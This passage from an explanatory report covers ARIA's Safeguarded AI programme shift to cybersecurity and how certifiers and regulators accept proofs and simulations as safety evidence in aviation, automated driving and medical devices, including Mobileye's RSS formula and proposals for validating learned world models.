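In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part before choosing a team for its main phase, which it had scheduled to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities the team would have developed to arrive soon anyway, and thought he would more likely than not have selected nobody. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

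In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of physical applications, for reasons explained on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. They were based on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA considers that hypothesis falsified, and decided to concentrate on cybersecurity, where it thought the need was most urgent.

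Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The programme's main product is an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write verified software and models. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later targets. She suggests that verification of climate, weather and epidemic models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. For example, a proof might show that no water disappears between two parts of a climate model, but not that its rainfall forecasts are right.

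ARIA's case for starting with cybersecurity depends on the same distinction between systems with known rules and the rest of the world. An attacker who can only send bits through wires has to exploit code that behaves in unintended ways. Engineers can in principle specify everything that code should do and prove that it does nothing else. A programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had already produced verified flight software that expert attackers could not break, including for a manned helicopter. But ARIA estimates that attacks exploiting code account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that use deceived employees, compromised suppliers and similar means. Software also has a model gap, because even the processors it runs on are often described only in long, ambiguous documents.

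ARIA ended the plan before any team had tried to build the full system, so the programme has not tested whether a gatekeeper can run a power grid safely. None of ARIA's stated reasons was that a physical model had failed. The decision is better evidence about timing than about feasibility, since Dalrymple wanted results sooner because he expected AI to change society sooner, and he observed that feedback in information technology is much faster. Success in cybersecurity would not show that a gatekeeper can control physical systems safely either, because verifying a firewall does not require physical measurements such as braking distances. ARIA had left verified software out of its 2024 call, partly because people already believed it was possible, and had pointed out that the world model for such software is implicit in the specification.

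The pilot projects continued, and University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes plans for two of the nine. SAGEflex would coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid using AI agents that learn to act together. Grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The other project would use PRISM to verify AI systems that manage business processes.

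ARIA has published a short account of the results of a third pilot, SAILS, led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners. This is roughly what ARIA had asked of the pilots. ARIA had left working prototypes, and any proof that they were safe, to the phase it cancelled.

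## What certifiers and regulators accept

Aviation, road transport and medicine have rules on when certifiers and regulators may accept a proof or a simulation as safety evidence. Most of these rules predate world models that generate camera images, so they fit hand-written software and equations better than learned simulators.

### Checking someone else's evidence

Suppose the cart's developer sends its safety proof to an assessor at the warehouse's insurer. She can run the proof through a checker in minutes without having to trust whoever found it. The developer can keep its planner secret, because the theorem covers every planner that respects *G*. But the rest of her review takes expertise. She has to read the model closely enough to notice errors such as a condition that ends every run just before the crash. She also needs the measurements behind the 5 m/s² figure, and evidence that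 the cart runs the controller described in the proof.

If a developer reports 3 million simulated trips without a collision, a certifier needs four things to check the claim: the simulator, the controller that drove, the rules for drawing trips at random, and the random seeds, which make a program repeat the same random choices. She can then rerun a random sample of the trips. If one in 1,000 of the reported results were false, rerunning 3,000 trips would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

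Rerunning the trips also repeats the simulator's errors, so the assessor needs the data from the developer's comparisons with the real cart. She also needs the version history, because a comparison made with version 7 may not hold for version 9. She can't see any runs the developer left out. A cart that collides once in a million trips has a 5% chance of passing this test, so a developer who kept trying new seeds would pass after about 20 attempts on average. The assessor can prevent this by choosing the seeds herself.

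### Proofs about aircraft software

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts programs into levels A to E according to the harm a failure could cause. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, while level D has 26. DO-333, a supplement that the standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets out how formal analysis can meet some of these objectives in place of reviews or tests. The FAA has recognised it since 2013.

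To use formal verification as evidence for certification, developers must write their models in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify every assumption, and show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. To replace tests of the compiled program with a proof, they must either analyse the compiled program itself or prove the property for the source code and show that compilation preserves it.

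Developers normally also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. To replace that measurement, they must show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended data flows or unreachable code. If they rely on a tool's output without checking it some other way, they have to qualify the tool. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs for part of its aircraft software. Some tests on the real computer are still required, because a proof about a program does not show that the program works with the hardware.

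DO-333 gives credit for claims about software, such as a claim that the cart's program commands full braking whenever *G* is false. A claim that the cart stops before the obstacle is outside that scope because it also depends on the brakes and the floor. The safety assessment of the whole system covers whether *G* is the right requirement, and the ACAS X proofs addressed a question of that kind. DO-178C also expects developers to trace code back to requirements, which is difficult for a neural network's weights.

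### The EU's credibility assessment

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses, such as shuttles on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Manufacturers may support their case with virtual tests, but they have to show that their simulation tools are credible. The assessment consists of these steps:

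1. *Management.* The manufacturer records the changes in each release, stores every version that produced data for certification, and keeps a way to trace results to the version that produced them.
2. *Expertise.* It documents the training of the people who validate the simulator and of those who use it.
3. *Data.* It documents the data used for validation, shows that they cover the functions it wants to simulate, and explains how it calibrated the model. It must be able to repeat any random run exactly.
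4. *Description.* It states the purpose, assumptions and known limits of the simulator, and justifies how much disagreement with reality it will tolerate.
5. *Criticality.* The assessment considers how badly people could be hurt and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system. This determines whether a tool needs the full assessment.
6. *Verification.* The manufacturer looks for flaws in the code and for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour. It also estimates numerical errors and identifies the inputs that affect the results most.
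7. *Validation.* It compares simulated and real results, such as speeds, detection rates or the moment braking begins, in scenarios that cover as much of the intended use as possible.
8. *Uncertainty.* It calculates how uncertainty in the data, parameters and structure of the model affects the results, and adds safety margins where necessary.

The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests of its own.

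Step 6 should reveal the error in the cart simulator, which predicts a stop in 9.5 m when the equations give 10 m. Step 7 would reveal the wet-floor problem only if somebody included a wet floor. The manufacturer sets its own threshold for acceptable agreement, so a lot depends on how critically the authority reads the justification. The authority may not overrule the manufacturer's judgement of its own team's expertise.

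The regulation also expects the validation scenarios to be sufficient to show that the simulator will perform the same way in other scenarios. For a model based on equations of motion, an engineer can argue that the same equations apply at an untested speed. A similar argument is much harder to make for a learned model, since the video models Kang and colleagues tested failed outside their training range.

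The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left the credibility assessment unchanged. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. The Commission wants to lift this limit first for automated valet parking. Cars with this feature must now avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path while driving at no more than 30 km/h. For faster vehicles, the 2022 regulation accepts that some collisions are unavoidable, for example when another car cuts in too closely.

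### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, voted for a global technical regulation on automated driving, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The vote did not change any national law. Each party is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and a party that decides it can't must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

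A parallel regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is meant for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July 2026 and will treat it as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. In principle, a manufacturer could include a proof in the safety case, for example that its emergency braking software always responds within a set time. Authorities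 would evaluate whether the test environments, including simulations, are suitable, and could demand audits or further tests.

A late amendment to the global text requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a European Commission proposal that explains how authorities can confirm a manufacturer's results. They may use virtual tests, which should stay within the toolchain's limits. But an authority that ran these tests in the manufacturer's own simulator would repeat the manufacturer's errors, so it should also confirm some results on a test track.

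Many details are unsettled. The UN's working party on automated vehicles expects to put a guidance document to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Separate talks cover whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations, and GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, safety margins and assessors' qualifications among the open issues there.

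### More rigour where errors do more harm

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which its developers had calibrated on pieces of about 3 cubic inches, but the engineers thought this piece might measure 1,920 cubic inches. Crater predicted deep damage to the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted the result because Crater was known to exaggerate the damage from small pieces. The foam had broken a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

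NASA developed its standard for models and simulations partly in response to this accident. The first edition, from 2008, rates a result's credibility from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including validation, the origin of the input data and the model's record in earlier use. A project sets the credibility it needs based on how serious a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the model. In the Columbia case, the lives of the crew depended on a program that engineers were using far outside its tested range.

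The American Society of Mechanical Engineers applies the same principle to medical devices in its standard V&V 40 (2018). Developers first state the question and what the model will contribute to the answer. They then assess "model risk", which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. Higher model risk calls for stronger evidence of credibility. The table applies this reasoning to four uses of the same cart simulator.

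| Use of the simulator | Other evidence | Harm if the simulator is wrong | Evidence an assessor might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the faster of two routes | Real trips on both routes | Late deliveries | A few comparisons with real trips |
| Decide which brake tests to run first | The brake tests themselves | A fault found later than necessary | Checks that the simulator ranks past tests correctly |
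| Set the cart's distance from shelves | A proof that limits its speed near them | Damaged goods | Validation for normal loads and floors |
| Replace real tests around people | None | Serious injury | Validation across all conditions of use, measured uncertainty and independent review |

In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts several kinds of evidence that a model is credible, including bench tests, animal or patient data and checks of the code. The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models, so a developer who replaced the equations with a neural network couldn't expect it to apply.

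In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of control systems that decide how much insulin to give. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator, which combines equations for glucose and insulin in the body with 300 virtual patients whose bodies respond differently. A developer can test a controller on all of them, including those most likely to suffer dangerously low blood sugar. Developers could use the results to show that a controller was safe enough to try on people, but they still had to run those human tests before it could be sold.

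### Mobileye's formula for safe driving

The model of reasonable driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed in 2017, mentioned earlier, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its formula for how far a car should stay behind another is:

*d* ≥ *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/2*B* − *v*ᶠ²/2*B*ᶠ

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *T* its response time, *A* its maximum acceleration during that time, and *B* the braking it is guaranteed to apply afterwards. The front car has speed *v*ᶠ and brakes at no more than *B*ᶠ. If the front car is stationary, its term disappears and the formula becomes the cart's condition *G*.

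Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with *T* = 0.5 s and *A* = 2 m/s². If the car behind brakes at 4 m/s² and the one in front at up to 8 m/s², the safe distance is 79 m. If the car behind can brake at 6 m/s², the safe distance falls to 39 m. An outsider can check the algebra, and after a crash an investigator can use recorded speeds and distances to check whether the car kept a safe distance.

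The IEEE, an engineering standards body, published standard 2846 in 2022 to make such models more consistent. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake, but does not set the numbers. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already sets some. It determines when a car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in, using a formula that allows for a delay of 0.35 s and braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car is not required to avoid the collision if the other vehicle cuts in less than 11.8 m ahead.

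*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) objects that real braking varies with slopes, curves and road surfaces, and may change partway through a stop. The paper also finds a gap in the original distance formula, which compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a truck travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², and a car behind it travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 9 m/s². Both need 50 m to stop, so without a response delay the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But a car that started right behind the truck would hit it immediately. A proof checker would not flag this, because the stopping-point arithmetic is correct.

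Koopman and colleagues extend the formula to cover such collisions, and suggest dividing the operating conditions into small regions with separate limits. This division allows shorter distances on good roads, but the proof holds as long as the car recognises which region it is in. The cart has the same problem telling a wet floor from a dry one.

Another objection is that the formulas assume correct distances and speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a car can combine several sensing systems that fail independently, so each needs far less testing than a single system would. But heavy rain could degrade cameras and lidar at the same time, just as the dust cloud blinds both of the cart's sensors.

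Critics also worry that cautious assumptions will produce following gaps that other drivers pull into. Engineers can shorten the gaps by assuming that the car in front brakes less sharply. In the example, lowering the assumed maximum braking from 8 to 6 m/s² cuts the distance from 79 to 60 m, but the guarantee no longer covers an emergency stop at 8 m/s².

### Simulation and road data

Developers can instead measure how a whole driving system performs in simulated traffic and on real roads, as Waymo does. Road data include perception errors, odd human behaviour and other problems that nobody thought to write into a formula. They also include actual collisions, which matter more to the public than who was at fault under RSS.

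Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that validating a simulator can be as hard as validating the driving policy. Suppose a simulator predicts one policy's crash rate perfectly. Developers then change the policy, and the new version very occasionally makes a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not model that confusion, even though it was accurate for the old policy. The objection is strongest for very rare crashes, because developers can recheck predictions of common events with a small number of real drives after each change.

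Real miles accumulate slowly. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 50,000 km a year, would need almost six years without a death to reach Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Supporters of this approach can reply that injuries and near misses provide evidence much sooner, and that a small fleet limits the harm while developers learn.

EU rules require manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authorities without delay and to show each year that performance on the road is consistent with the pre-approval assessment. If a simulator overestimated safety, these reports could reveal the error, but only after people had been exposed to the risk.

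### Proposals for learned world models

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* extends an existing set of principles for overseeing AI to learned simulators. It responds to a brief in which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI warns that a world model can be "a counterfeit of physical reality that can look flawless while being wrong". Because such an error can spread unnoticed, the post argues that developers should validate a model before anyone relies on it.

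According to the post, a model of any type needs validation when its output moves physical equipment, informs a safety decision or supports a certificate. Developers who train a system in simulation would have to test it in the real world before deployment, measure how well its behaviour transfers, and show that it stays safe when it meets something the simulator left out. They would also have to protect the training data, sensors and simulator against tampering.

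The proposed time-stamped record would include what the system perceived, what state it inferred, what it did, the versions of the model and simulator, the decisions of any safety layer, and human interventions. If the cart crashed on a wet floor, investigators could learn from the record that the cart had inferred a dry floor and that the filter had therefore approved its acceleration. They could also find every other cart that used the same version. The post describes rigid rules as premature and sets no numerical thresholds, so an assessor would still have to decide how many real trials are enough.

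At the University of York's centre for assuring autonomy, Zou wants the model to represent cause and effect, its own uncertainty, and the assumptions and safety limits that today's learned models leave out. A model might learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an assessor needs to know how reduced visibility affects a particular vehicle's safety. Zou also warns that the simulator, planner, runtime monitor and safety case may each rest on different ideas of acceptable risk. For the cart, the simulator might include wet floors while the safety case assumes dry ones. Zou plans to address these problems with "structural causal world models", but the post does not specify validation tests or records.

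No authority appears to have publicly accepted a learned world model as the primary evidence that a physical system is safe. Learned components may already play a smaller part in some approvals, but this is hard to check because approval files are often confidential. The EU's credibility rules apply to any simulation model, so a learned one could qualify if its manufacturer can complete every step. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and do not first need federal approval for their simulators, so Waymo's use of generated roads does not set a precedent for regulatory acceptance.
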